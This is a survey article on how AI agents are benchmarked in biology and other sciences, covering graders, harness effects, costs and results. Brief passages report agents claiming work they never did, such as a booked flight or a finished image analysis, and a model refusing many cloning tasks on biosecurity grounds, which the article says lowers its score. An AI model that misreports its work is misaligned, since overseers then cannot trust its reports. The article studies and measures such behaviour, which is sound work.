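# Benchmarks for AI agents in biology, medicine and other scientific fields

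## What these benchmarks measure and how they differ from chatbot tests

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most early benchmarks for AI in science worked like a written exam, in which the system read a question and gave an answer. More recent ones test AI agents, which are systems that can run software, search databases and work on a single problem for hours. In these tests, the agent is given a piece of research or clinical work, such as a folder of gene-sequencing files and a question about them, and its result is scored.

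### The basic terms

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes the AI company's own set of 99 bioinformatics questions. In one question, the system is given RNA sequences from a patient's sample and has to name the virus that infected the patient.

The *model* is the language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it can explain what RNA sequencing is, but it cannot open the patient's files. An *agent* is a model run in a loop in which it can call tools, read the results and decide its next step. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard loop, in which the model writes down a thought, takes an action, reads the resulting observation and starts again. With the patient's sample, it might make a *tool call*, such as a command that filters out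 the human sequences, see how many sequences are left, and then decide to make another call that compares those with a database of viral genomes.

The commands run in a *workspace*, an isolated computer that holds the data. In the virus example it also holds a few standard bioinformatics programs, and the agent may install others. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies the prompt and the tools, passes commands to the workspace, returns the results and ends the run when time is up. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. How much the harness affects scores is unsettled. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark on microscope images, cites a finding from biomedical data analysis that changing the harness affects scores more than moving to a new generation of models does. In *OmicsBench*,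 Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) ran two models in a general harness and in the one their maker supplies, and the scores differed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two models are too few to settle the question, and *OmicsBench* draws no conclusion about harnesses.

A benchmark can score an agent's work against a reference answer or a rubric. For the infected patient, the *reference answer* is the virus that a PCR test, a separate laboratory method, had already identified. Some tasks, such as interpreting gene activity in thousands of individual cells in writing, have no single answer. For these, experts can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points. One criterion might award points for comparing patients rather than single cells, since cells from the same person are not independent observations. *CytoCoScientist* (Huo, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an analysis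 that needs redoing because it treats such cells as independent. A *model grader* is a language model that reads the answer and awards the points.

Each type of grader has trade-offs. According to Anthropic, code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it fails valid answers in an unexpected form. A model grader can handle varied wording, but its scores can change from one run to the next, and someone has to check them against human judgement. Human experts set the standard for grading, but they are slow and expensive.

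### Two ways of testing a chatbot

The older way to test a model is to give it an exam. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test usually known as MMLU, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The questions came from free online sources and include practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. In one of these, a man has low blood calcium after surgeons removed his thyroid and tied off several vessels in his neck, and the model has to choose which of four vessels they damaged. The model gives a probability to each letter from A to D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this format because free text is hard to score. Guessing scores 25% on average. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with an estimated 89.8% for experts.

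By mid-2024 the leading models scored about 88%, and errors in the test accounted for some of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 of the questions by hand that year and estimated that 6.5% of the whole set contained an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions.

GPQA, from 2023, raised the difficulty with graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that a web search would not answer. One example asks which of four mitochondrial proteins a father is least likely to pass on to his children. The answer is the one whose gene is in the mitochondria's own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. On the 198 hardest questions, the Diamond set, experts with doctorates score 65% and skilled non-experts 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Models have long since passed both figures. In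 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* with 95.45%, and Vals AI no longer runs new models on it. Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them.

The other way is to ask people which answer they like better. The best-known example is a free website described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models reply side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. A statistical method called Bradley–Terry uses the votes to give each model a strength ξ, which determines its rank. The probability that model A beats model B is 1/(1 + e^(ξB − ξA)), so equal strengths give 50% and a lead of one unit gives 73%.

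By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, and Chiang and colleagues found that these votes agreed well with those of expert raters. The ranking is therefore a fair guide to which replies people prefer. The votes are a less steady measure of whether the preferred reply is good. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1.26 million votes on models that had not changed over the period. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while in 2024 the stronger model in a pair kept winning as often as before.

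### Why neither shows whether a system can do research

The writer of a multiple-choice question has already done most of the research by picking out the facts that matter and narrowing the possible answers to four. Models can also guess. On multiple-choice problems about DNA cloning in FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench*, some models beat chance by ruling out unlikely options and declining the hard questions, without being able to work out any of the answers. A model may also know about a procedure without being able to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues give an early example from GPT-3, a model now long out of date, which correctly listed the order of operations in arithmetic and then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

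A single question cannot test how a system handles steps that depend on earlier ones, either. Shaked and Nagisetty split each analysis into linked subtasks, and every system they tested scored lower on the subtasks that built on its own earlier answers. Results also vary between attempts. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

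Votes have a different weakness because the voter sees only the text. The average prompt on Chatbot Arena was about 95 tokens (words or parts of words), far too short to hold a dataset. A reply can also report work that never happened. In Anthropic's example, a travel agent program says it has booked a flight, and the proper test is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In microscopy, *BIABench* records runs that end with a claim of completion, but it scores the image outlines the agent delivers rather than the claim. Similarly, a well-written experimental plan may still fail in the lab. Some parts of a plan can be checked directly. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) test the DNA primers that a model designs by simulating PCR.

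The table compares the three kinds of test. The agent column describes *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), in which agents try to redo the data analysis of published biology studies. The figures for votes come from Chiang and colleagues, and the cost of a fixed question is calculated from the prices and token counts that Vals AI lists for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | Fixed questions | Preference votes | Study-length agent task |
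|---|---|---|---|
| What the system gets | A question and four options | Whatever the visitor types | A research objective, instructions on method, and raw data (67 GB on average) |
| Steps | One reply | 1.3 turns of conversation on average | 695 model turns over 6.8 hours on average |
| Tools | None needed | None needed | A workspace with bioinformatics software |
| What it hands in | One letter | A written reply | Four to 14 data files |
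| What counts as correct | The one right option | Nothing; the preferred reply wins | A file close enough to the published one to keep its biological meaning |
| Who judges | A program that reads off the letter | The person who asked | A program, with a pass mark based on experts' ratings |
| Cost | At most about 9 cents a question | Free to the voter; about 8,000 votes per model | $43 per attempt on average, $525 at most |

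All 198 GPQA Diamond questions therefore cost about $18 to run. The 260 runs in Koch and colleagues (13 models on 20 tasks each) cost about $11,000 at the average price per run. Some agent tests are cheaper. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) covers nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. By contrast, running one frontier model through a single benchmark, GAIA, cost $2,829, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). High prices keep the number of tasks small, which makes the results statistically weaker. With 20 tasks, each one determines a twentieth of the final score.

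### From question sets to whole studies

Benchmarks moved from questions to studies in about two years. MMLU and GPQA tested knowledge and reasoning across many fields. In July 2024 FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate scientific research, released LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 questions on a biologist's everyday tasks: finding a result in a paper or a database, reading a figure, handling a DNA sequence and working with a protocol. The questions were still multiple choice because FutureHouse did not yet trust models to mark free answers. The models had no tools, although the human participants could use any except AI chatbots. BixBench followed in 2025 with real datasets to analyse. In 2026 the tasks quickly got longer. Koch and colleagues report that models needed 11 to 18 minutes for a problem in CompBioBench, a set from the drug companies Genentech and Roche, and most of a working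 day for one in their own BixBench3. OmicsBench, from October 2026, has 97 tasks made of 662 linked subtasks. Its slowest agent averaged 3.6 hours per task, and the best reached a mean score of 0.57 out of 1 without feedback.

The older benchmarks are now of little use for measuring progress. In *rip classic benchmarks*, Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and considers its design obsolete: short, text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts did better than models. Laurent and colleagues report scores near the ceiling or above the human level on several parts of LAB-Bench, while its database questions are still difficult for current models. The human scores call for some caution. FutureHouse warned from the start that its human participants often did not think the cloning problems, on which models now outperform people, were worth their time.

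### Why science is hard to score

The obvious way to judge software is to check whether it runs and passes its tests, and SWE-bench, the standard benchmark for coding agents, does this. Anthropic observes that no agent benchmark in science has become as widely accepted. It gives three reasons and illustrates each with metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes.

One difficulty in grading is that many methods can be valid. Metformin works for some patients and not for others. To find out why, a researcher could compare the genomes of the two groups, or sequence their gut bacteria, which help to break the drug down. Both approaches are sensible, so a benchmark that accepts only one would mark down good work that used the other. BixBench avoids this by scoring only the conclusion. BixBench3 instead prescribes the method, since a valid alternative could produce a file that does not match the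 published one. Gene names cause a similar problem. CD274 is also called PD-L1 and B7-H1, and a program that compares strings of letters would mark two of the three names wrong. Shaked and Nagisetty therefore have their graders look genes up in a reference database.

Scoring an agent's conclusion is also difficult because biological data are noisy, and small, defensible choices can reverse a result. In 2011 a paper reported a genetic variant that predicts the response to metformin. The finding held up in two groups of patients and had a plausible mechanism. A year later the Diabetes Prevention Program tested the same variant in people with pre-diabetes and found no such effect. A pooled analysis of five groups then concluded that the effect was real but smaller than first reported. A benchmark that took its reference answer from any one of these papers would have failed an agent that faithfully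 reproduced another. SciGym, a simulated biology laboratory, avoids this problem because its designers know the hidden mechanism, but Anthropic notes that nobody knows how well success in the simulation carries over to real data.

Agents would be most useful on questions that nobody can answer yet, but these questions have no reference answers. Researchers are still not certain of metformin's main target in the body, for example, so a benchmark could not confirm today that an agent had proposed the right one. Measurements can sometimes provide the answer when experts can't. CASP, a long-running competition in predicting the shapes of proteins, compares predictions with crystal structures that are not yet public, so no expert has to work out the shape unaided. CASP covers a narrow kind of task, but BioMysteryBench applies the idea more broadly by taking its answers from facts about the samples,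 such as the infected patient's PCR result. It includes some questions that none of the experts who tried them could solve. Anthropic concedes that when no model has solved such a question either, there is no way to be sure whether it is extremely hard or impossible.

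## From exam question to research task

An AI system can answer a question about a chart in a scientific paper much more easily when it is given the chart than when it must first find the paper. LABBench2, a set of 1,912 biology tasks from the company Edison Scientific, can measure such differences because Laurent and colleagues pose many of its questions in more than one form.

### What LAB-Bench made easy

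LAB-Bench, the 2024 predecessor, had eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The hardest set had 41 problems in molecular cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA so that cells can copy them. FutureHouse expected each problem to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes.

The models of the time did worse than the human participants almost everywhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat the humans on tables, counting only the questions it chose to answer. On figures, every other model scored close to chance. FutureHouse kept a fifth of the questions private to check later whether models had trained on the public ones. Researchers still use the public questions. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which describes a system that gives agents evidence from the life sciences, reports results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on four of the eight sets, with and without that evidence.

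Laurent and colleagues now see several features of LAB-Bench as compromises. Its questions were multiple choice, which made grading simple. It put DNA sequences in the prompt, although a biologist would open a file or look the sequence up, and it supplied figures and tables as separate images without the rest of the paper. In LABBench2, the system writes its own answer to every question. It may have to read a sequence from a file or fetch it from a database, and it may have to find a figure in a given paper or find the paper first.

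The tasks fall into five categories. The table shows the best scores on Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard, which covers models from late 2025 and early 2026 such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Category | Set | Tasks | What the system has to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | LitQA3 | 168 | Find a paper and answer from its full text | 85.1% |
| | PatentQA | 121 | Find a patent and answer from it | 90.9% |
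| | TrialQA | 120 | Find a clinical trial and answer from its record | 93.3% |
| | SourceQuality | 150 | Explain why a review excluded a study | 90.0% |
| | SuppQA2 | 125 | Find a detail in a paper's supplementary files | 36.8% |
| | FigQA2 | 303 | Read a figure (101 questions in three forms) | 42.6% to 66.3% |
| | TableQA2 | 300 | Read a table (100 questions in three forms) | 70.0% to 95.0% |
| Data access | DbQA2 | 86 | Look up a fact in a biological database | 45.3% |
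| Protocol troubleshooting | ProtocolQA2 | 125 | Find the error in a laboratory procedure | 61.6% |
| Molecular biology | SeqQA2 | 400 | Analyse or design a sequence | 44.2% |
| Experiment planning | CloningQA | 14 | Design a complete cloning procedure | 35.7% |

Two thirds of the tasks concern literature, and only 14 concern planning an experiment. But the leaderboard's overall score is an unweighted average over 15 sets of tasks, and each form of the figure and table questions is a separate set. One cloning task therefore counts almost 29 times as much as one sequence question, and reading figures and tables makes up 40% of the score.

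### One figure question in three forms

Suppose a paper on zebrafish contains a bar chart of heart rate at five doses of a drug. The question is at which dose the rate first drops below that of untreated fish.

In the easiest form, the system gets the chart as an image. It has to find the bar for the untreated fish and compare the others with it in order of dose. LAB-Bench tested the same skill, but with multiple-choice questions. In the second form, the system gets the whole paper as a PDF and has to find the right figure among the text and other charts. In the hardest form, it gets only the question. It has to identify the paper from details in the question, obtain the full text, and then find and read the figure. Laurent and colleagues included the easier forms to show how much retrieval, or finding the right source, limits a model's performance.

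| Form | What the system gets besides the question | What this form adds | Best score on figures | Best score on tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | The figure or table alone | Reading it | 66.3% | 95.0% |
| Paper | The whole paper as a PDF | Finding the figure or table in the paper | 64.4% | 88.0% |
| Retrieval | Nothing | Finding the paper | 42.6% | 70.0% |

GPT-5.2 has the best score in all three forms of the figure questions, so those scores can be compared within a single model. Out of 101 questions, it answered about 67 correctly when given the image, 65 when it had to find the figure in the PDF, and 43 when it also had to obtain the paper. If GPT-5.2 reads a figure equally well regardless of how it got the figure, it found the right one in about two thirds of cases when given no document (42.6 divided by 64.4). The three table scores come from three different models, so the differences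 between them are a rougher guide to the effect of each added step.

Models seem to struggle mainly after they have found the paper, when they need something other than its running text. Laurent and colleagues interpret their results the same way. Finding the paper is probably not the main obstacle, since GPT-5.2 answers about 80% of the LitQA3 questions, which also come without a document.

Two other systems show a similar pattern. Both papers report a single FigQA2 score, presumably for the default form, in which the system gets no document. *BioMedArena* (2026), a toolkit for building biomedical research agents, gave six Gemini and Claude models tools that return only text, and they averaged about 26%. *A Multimodal Literature Agent as Substrate for Autonomous Biology Research* describes an agent that searches for figures directly, zooms in on them over several rounds, and can decline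 to answer when it has the wrong figure. It scored 62.5%, almost as much as GPT-5.2 when given the PDF. Better underlying models may explain part of the gap, but access to the images seems to explain more of it.

Even when given the right image, the best model gets a third of the figure questions wrong, compared with one in twenty of the table questions.

### How experts write and check the questions

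Contractors wrote most of the literature questions. They held a doctorate in biology or a related field, or were working towards one. They started from papers, figures and tables that Edison Scientific supplied, or from papers they chose themselves. Other contractors and the company's scientists then reviewed each question and sent it back for revision over several rounds.

The most important rule was that each question could be answered only from its source. For the zebrafish chart, the answer could not appear in any other paper or in the text of the same paper, because a system could then answer without looking at the chart. The writers also had to make sure that no other source contradicted the answer. Reviewers checked both points again, confirmed that the answer was correct and present in the source, and judged whether a retrieval question contained enough information to identify the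 paper.

The rule makes a correct answer good evidence that the system reached the source. It also leads question writers to choose facts that appear in exactly one place, often details. A scientist reviewing a field spends more time on findings that several papers support or dispute, and LitQA3 tests little of that work.

The questions on source quality are closer to a research task. A systematic review gathers the studies on a medical question and records which ones its authors excluded and why. Laurent and colleagues took 100 open-access reviews, extracted a precise research question from each, and turned the excluded studies into 150 tasks. In each task, the system receives the study's identifier and the research question, is told that a panel of experts found the study unsuitable, and must give the panel's reason. It gets no checklist of common faults. Laurent and colleagues checked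 the tasks by hand to make sure an expert could answer from the research question and the study's design alone.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.0% on this set. But the prompt reveals the verdict, so a high score is no evidence that a model would notice an unsuitable study without a hint. The reviews are also free to read online, so an agent with web access might find the panel's reason there.

For the protocol questions, an expert takes a laboratory procedure and introduces one error that would clearly ruin the experiment, such as a changed incubation temperature. The procedures come from the public site protocols.io, the methods sections of Cell Press journals, and the experts, who contributed some unpublished ones. The question describes the failed result, and the system has to name the error that would cause it, in some cases using a PDF of the full protocol. The prompt asks for only one error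 because models tend to suggest several changes at once, and a long enough list would probably include the right one.

A planted error gives the grader a definite answer to compare with. Real failures are less clear-cut, because an experiment can go wrong for several reasons at once or for one that the written protocol does not mention. Even with planted errors, the best model found only 61.6% of them.

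### Where the lost points went

Every model that Laurent and colleagues tested scored lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench in every task family the two share. The drop ranges from 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model and the family. Laurent and colleagues attribute it to open answers and more realistic settings together and do not measure the two separately. Most of the questions are also new, so a direct comparison of the two benchmarks cannot separate these causes.

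Lucky guesses can explain only a limited part of the drop. Suppose each question has four options, and a model can answer a share p of the questions without them and picks at random on the rest. Its score is p + (1 − p)/4 with the options and p without them, so removing them lowers its score by (1 − p)/4. The loss is 10 points if p is 60%, and it can never exceed 25, so under these assumptions blind guessing alone cannot account for even the smallest drop. Options also let a model rule out implausible answers or recognise one it would not have produced unaided, so removing them may well lower scores further.

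The effect of retrieval is easier to isolate. The best score is 24 points lower on figure questions and 25 points lower on table questions when the system receives no document than when it receives the image, so retrieval could explain a large part of the drop in those two families. It cannot explain the drop on protocol questions, where scores fell by at least 26 points even though the system receives the protocol. The likely causes there are open answers and longer, more complex protocols.

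Some LitQA3 questions are old LAB-Bench questions that Laurent and colleagues reworded to work without answer options. Comparing scores on the two versions would show the effect of open response by itself, but the paper does not do this.

### What web search and code add

Laurent and colleagues ran each model once by itself and once with tools, mainly web search and code execution. With tools, GPT-5.2's average rose from 34.5% to 60.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 40.4% to 56.4%. The averages with tools cover 14 of the 15 sets, so the gains are approximate. The gains also varied enough between models to change the ranking, moving GPT-5.2 from fourth of five to first.

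Web search helps most on questions about papers, patents and trials. Code helps with sequences, where one wrong letter can spoil the answer and a program can track positions reliably. SeqQA2 has 20 kinds of task with 20 variants each. Models did worst when they had to pick out or change a short stretch within a long sequence. Code narrowed the gap between models across SeqQA2 and helped especially with calculations such as the share of the letters G and C in a piece of DNA. Models did slightly better with the sequence in the prompt than in a file, and very poorly when they had to fetch it themselves, even with tools. For cloning, however, two models with tools did better with files, probably because the sequences are often at least 3,000 letters long.

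Supplementary files remain difficult, with a best score of 36.8%. Laurent and colleagues suspect the cause is the variety of formats, since one paper may come with spreadsheets, PDFs and images.

Database questions are hard for a different reason. Even with tools, an agent has to find its way through a database's own structure and identifiers, and it may meet several entries with similar names. To choose the databases, Laurent and colleagues had a language model go through 1,000 recent biology preprints and list where their data came from or went. Experts edited and added to the list, which gave 43 sources. The question writers then looked for obscure details that a model would be unlikely to remember. GPT-5.2 without tools answered six of the 86 questions (7.0%), and the best score on the leaderboard is 45.3%.

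Better software around the model raises scores considerably. In *BioMedArena*, the toolkit's harness improved the same six models' scores by an average of 41.9 points on DbQA2, 38.1 on supplementary files and 52.0 on tables. Scores on all three sets rose from 10–25% to 50–65%. The models gained less than ten points on papers, patents and trials, where they already scored at least 75% without the harness. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that breaks sequence questions into explicit steps and runs each one as code. The agent raised four models' scores on SeqQA2 to between 66% and 75%. Some of the remaining failures were reasonable procedures that did not meet the checking program's exact criteria.

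An independent re-run of Laurent and colleagues' benchmark in June 2026 suggests that the published scores are fairly stable. It tested GPT-5.2 on six of the sets. The model scored 79.9% on LitQA3 with tools, compared with 81.5% originally, and answered five database questions correctly without tools, compared with six originally. It solved four of the 14 cloning tasks both times. That low score is partly due to refusals, since the model declined about 40% of the cloning tasks on biosecurity grounds in the re-run.

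GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model available only to approved organisations, showed its most notable improvement on the same cloning tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of 11 kinds of task. There are so few cloning tasks that each is worth seven percentage points, and a model that refuses less often would score higher even with the same skill.

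### Scores of later models

Overall scores rose quickly during 2026. GPT-5.2 led the original leaderboard with 60.9%. Google DeepMind's August model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), lists 82.1% for that model, 81.2% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 80.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 76.1% for the earlier Gemini 3.6 Flash. The card gives only one total per model, so it does not show whether database access also improved. A different harness or way of averaging could account for some of the rise.

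Google DeepMind's published comparison of its next generation, Gemini 4, with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 omits LABBench2. It includes a different science benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, on which Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 64.8%.

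## Tools, workspace and access to the web

GPT-5.2 did much better on LABBench2 with web search and code execution than without them. Besides the model, an agent's score depends on the tools it can call, the files and programs in its workspace, and the harness that connects these to the model. It also depends on access to the web, where the agent can find useful references and sometimes the answer itself.

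### What happens in a run

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) gives agents ten bioinformatics tasks. In the simplest, the agent measures gene activity. An active gene produces RNA copies called transcripts, and a sequencing machine reads short pieces of them. The agent has to work out how many pieces came from each transcript.

The agent begins the run with a system prompt and a task prompt. The system prompt, which is the same for all ten tasks, names the software environment and includes instructions to install missing packages and save the files from each stage in a separate folder. The task prompt gives the goal and the format of the result, in this case a table of transcripts and counts. The workspace holds two files of sequencing reads and a file of reference transcripts.

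The model's first tool call might list the files, and the harness adds the output to the conversation. The model then runs Salmon, a standard counting program, once to index the reference transcripts and once to match the reads to them. If a command fails, the model gets the error message and can try again. The agent stops once the finished table is in the results folder, and a grader compares the table with the reference answer. Researchers can check how the agent produced the table by reading the trace, a complete record of the run.

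Runs also have limits on time, memory and length. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a Python notebook that keeps variables between calls and returns a timeout message instead of a result if a single piece of code takes more than five minutes. Fa and colleagues chose only analyses that finish within four hours and need no more than 48 GB of memory. Harnesses can also cap the number of messages. If a long run exceeds the amount of text a model can take in, the harness has to shorten the earlier conversation. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists this among the things a harness controls, along with what the model sees at each step, whether to retry a failed call and when to stop.

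### What the workspace holds

A workspace for biology usually has Python, R and a command line, plus specialised programs for jobs such as aligning sequences or finding mutations. Fa and colleagues wrote their own solutions to five tasks as command-line scripts, using Python for three and R for two. The workspace may also hold reference data for the agent to compare the samples with, such as a genome or a database of known species. Packages for chemistry and materials calculate the properties of molecules and crystals.

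Isolated workspaces give every agent the same starting point, keep faulty commands from damaging anything outside, and prevent agents from reaching the reference answer. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a set of 98 tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, installs all the necessary software beforehand and cuts off the internet. Its grader runs in a separate environment. Fa and colleagues confine each agent to its own folder but allow internet access.

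### BioAgent Bench: finishing is easier than being right

BioAgent Bench uses a language model, GPT-5.1, as its grader. The grader receives the agent's folder structure, the final table and the reference answer, estimates how many steps the analysis needs, and counts how many the agent completed. The main score is the percentage of steps completed. The grader separately records whether the final table exists and whether it matches the reference answer, but its instructions prioritize completing the analysis over correct results. Only four of the ten tasks have an output that can be graded pass or fail.

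Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the steps, Gemini 3 Pro 96.6%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 92.5% each. The best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, reached 82.5%. Fa and colleagues care about open-weight models because a hospital can run them on its own computers without sending patient data to an AI company.

A completed analysis can still be unreliable, so Fa and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 four times on nine of the tasks and compared its final tables. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of entries that two tables share by the number that appear in either. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The nine tasks average 0.48. (The paper gives 0.43, which is the average if the tenth task, run only once, counts as zero.)

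They also altered the tasks by corrupting some of the data, adding a decoy file that the agent should ignore, or putting 808 to 1,877 words of irrelevant background before the prompt.

| Task | Noticed corrupted data | Ignored the decoy | Change in steps completed with the long prompt (points) | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease pathways in Alzheimer's mouse models | No | Yes | −12.5 | 0.16 |
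| Gene clusters in four bacterial genomes | No | No | −20 | 0.004 |
| Cystic fibrosis mutation in a family | No | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gene activity in yeast biofilms | Yes | Yes | −100 | 0.98 |
| Mutations in evolved *E. coli* | Yes | Yes | +75 | 0.00 |
| Variants in a human reference sample | Yes | Yes | −20 | One run only |
| Microbes in two water samples | Yes | No | −100 | 0.40 |
| Muscle cells before and after exercise | Yes | Yes | −100 | 0.11 |
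| Transcript counts | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| Viruses in a dolphin's faeces | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.67 |

The agent noticed the corruption in seven tasks, but carried on in at least four of them. In the muscle cell task it stopped, as an analyst should. In the cystic fibrosis task it worked through scrambled family data and produced a wrong result. Both decoy failures came from careless selection. For the bacterial genomes, the agent loaded every file with a certain ending, including the genome of an unrelated organism. For the water samples, it searched a database of viruses, although the task was about bacteria.

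The long prompts cut completion by 28 points on average. In three tasks the agent restated the instructions several times and quit without doing substantial work. But each alteration had only one run per task, and the 75-point improvement on *E. coli* suggests that these numbers depend heavily on chance.

### One model in several harnesses

Fa and colleagues ran nine models in both OpenAI's Codex and the open-source harness OpenCode. Five did better in Codex and four in OpenCode. Zhang and colleagues ran four models in both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and again some did better in one harness and some in the other. The table shows the percentage of steps completed for BioAgent Bench and the mean score out of 100 for SciWorkBench.

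| Benchmark | Model | Codex | Other harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioAgent Bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100.0 | 93.3 (OpenCode) |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 96.6 | 68.0 (OpenCode) |
| | Kimi K2 Thinking | 65.7 | 80.5 (OpenCode) |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 0.0 | 62.9 (OpenCode) |
| SciWorkBench | GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.9 | 47.0 (Claude Code) |
| | Kimi K3 | 40.8 | 47.4 (Claude Code) |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.6 | 22.1 (Claude Code) |
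| | Seed2.1 Pro | 37.6 | 32.0 (Claude Code) |

Qwen3-Coder's score of zero in Codex more likely means that the model and the harness could not exchange tool calls properly than that the model lacked bioinformatics knowledge. On SciWorkBench, the four models average 37.2 in Codex and 37.1 in Claude Code, so neither harness is better overall. But GLM-5.3-Flash ranks second of the four in Claude Code and last in Codex. The two best agents on the whole benchmark each paired a model with its maker's own harness. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 57.38 and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 57.31. They are effectively tied, especially since the grader was also GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, although the grading was blind.

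Some of these differences are noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the harness moved one model's score by up to four tasks, but repeating a run with the same settings moved another model's score by two. Larger tests also find real effects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*.

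How much the harness matters depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of the same models agree from one harness to another. The agreement was 0.85 (uncertainty range 0.63 to 0.95) on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the computations of published papers, but only 0.15 (0.004 to 0.58) on a test of web browsing. On 122 professional tasks reported by Snorkel AI, the model MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the same pass rate, 29.5%, in the Codex and Claude Code harnesses.

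A score measures a model and its harness together, so someone choosing an agent can compare these pairs directly. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends running each model in several harnesses to find out which model is better. Newer leaderboards at least name both the model and the harness. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page also lists the effort setting, tokens and cost beside each score. On that page, GPT-6 Astra scores 68.1% in Codex, at a cost of $4,997. In Google DeepMind's comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon beat GPT-6 Astra with a lower score, 64.8%.

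### AstaBench: the same tools for everyone, and a price

AstaBench, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tries to remove one of these differences by supplying the tools. It combines 11 sets of tasks, with more than 2,400 problems in total, on scientific literature, coding, data analysis and complete research projects. Most are in computer science, and biology appears mainly in questions about papers. Agents get the notebook and a tool for searching a large collection of scientific papers. Bragg and colleagues argue that without a shared search tool, nobody can tell whether the winning agent reasons better or just has better sources. Agents may use their own tools, but the leaderboard labels those that do.

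The leaderboard also reports cost, because an agent can often raise its score by answering a question many times and taking the most common answer. Ai2 calculates the cost from each run's token use and a fixed list of prices, so a later price cut does not make newer agents look more efficient. If Ai2 updates the list, it recalculates every entry.

The first round covered 57 agents. Ai2's own Asta v0, which passes each problem to a specialised sub-agent, came first with 53.0%. GPT-5 in ReAct, a plain version of the standard agent loop, was next with 44.0%. Asta v0's lead may come partly from its custom tools. GPT-5 did better than earlier models in ReAct but worse than them in several of Ai2's specialised agents, perhaps because its training favours the plain loop. Some models priced 3 to 25 times lower per token made an agent cost twice as much to run, because they took many extra steps or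 often got stuck in loops.

Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), published on 30 April, has the newest full round of results. All the new models ran in ReAct. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 58.0% at $3.54 per problem, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 55.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 54.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at $1.61 per problem, less than half the price of Opus 4.7, and led in coding, data analysis and, narrowly, literature. Opus 4.7 led overall because of its scores on the complete research projects, which a Claude model grades.

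Complete projects were by far the hardest part in the first round. Agents often completed 60–70% of the steps, but on the harder set the best agent finished only 3% of the projects without a fault. Bragg and colleagues explain the gap by calculating that if a project has ten steps, each with an independent 70% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

### SciAgentGym: long chains of tool calls

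*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests such chains directly. Its workspace has 1,780 scientific tools, each with fixed input and output types, so that the result of one can be passed to the next. In one chemistry task, the agent has to choose which of four molecules scores lowest on a formula for shape. It converts their names into structural codes and calls a tool to get their three-dimensional properties. The tool returns an error because a parameter is missing. The agent adds the parameter, gets the values and picks acenaphthylene.

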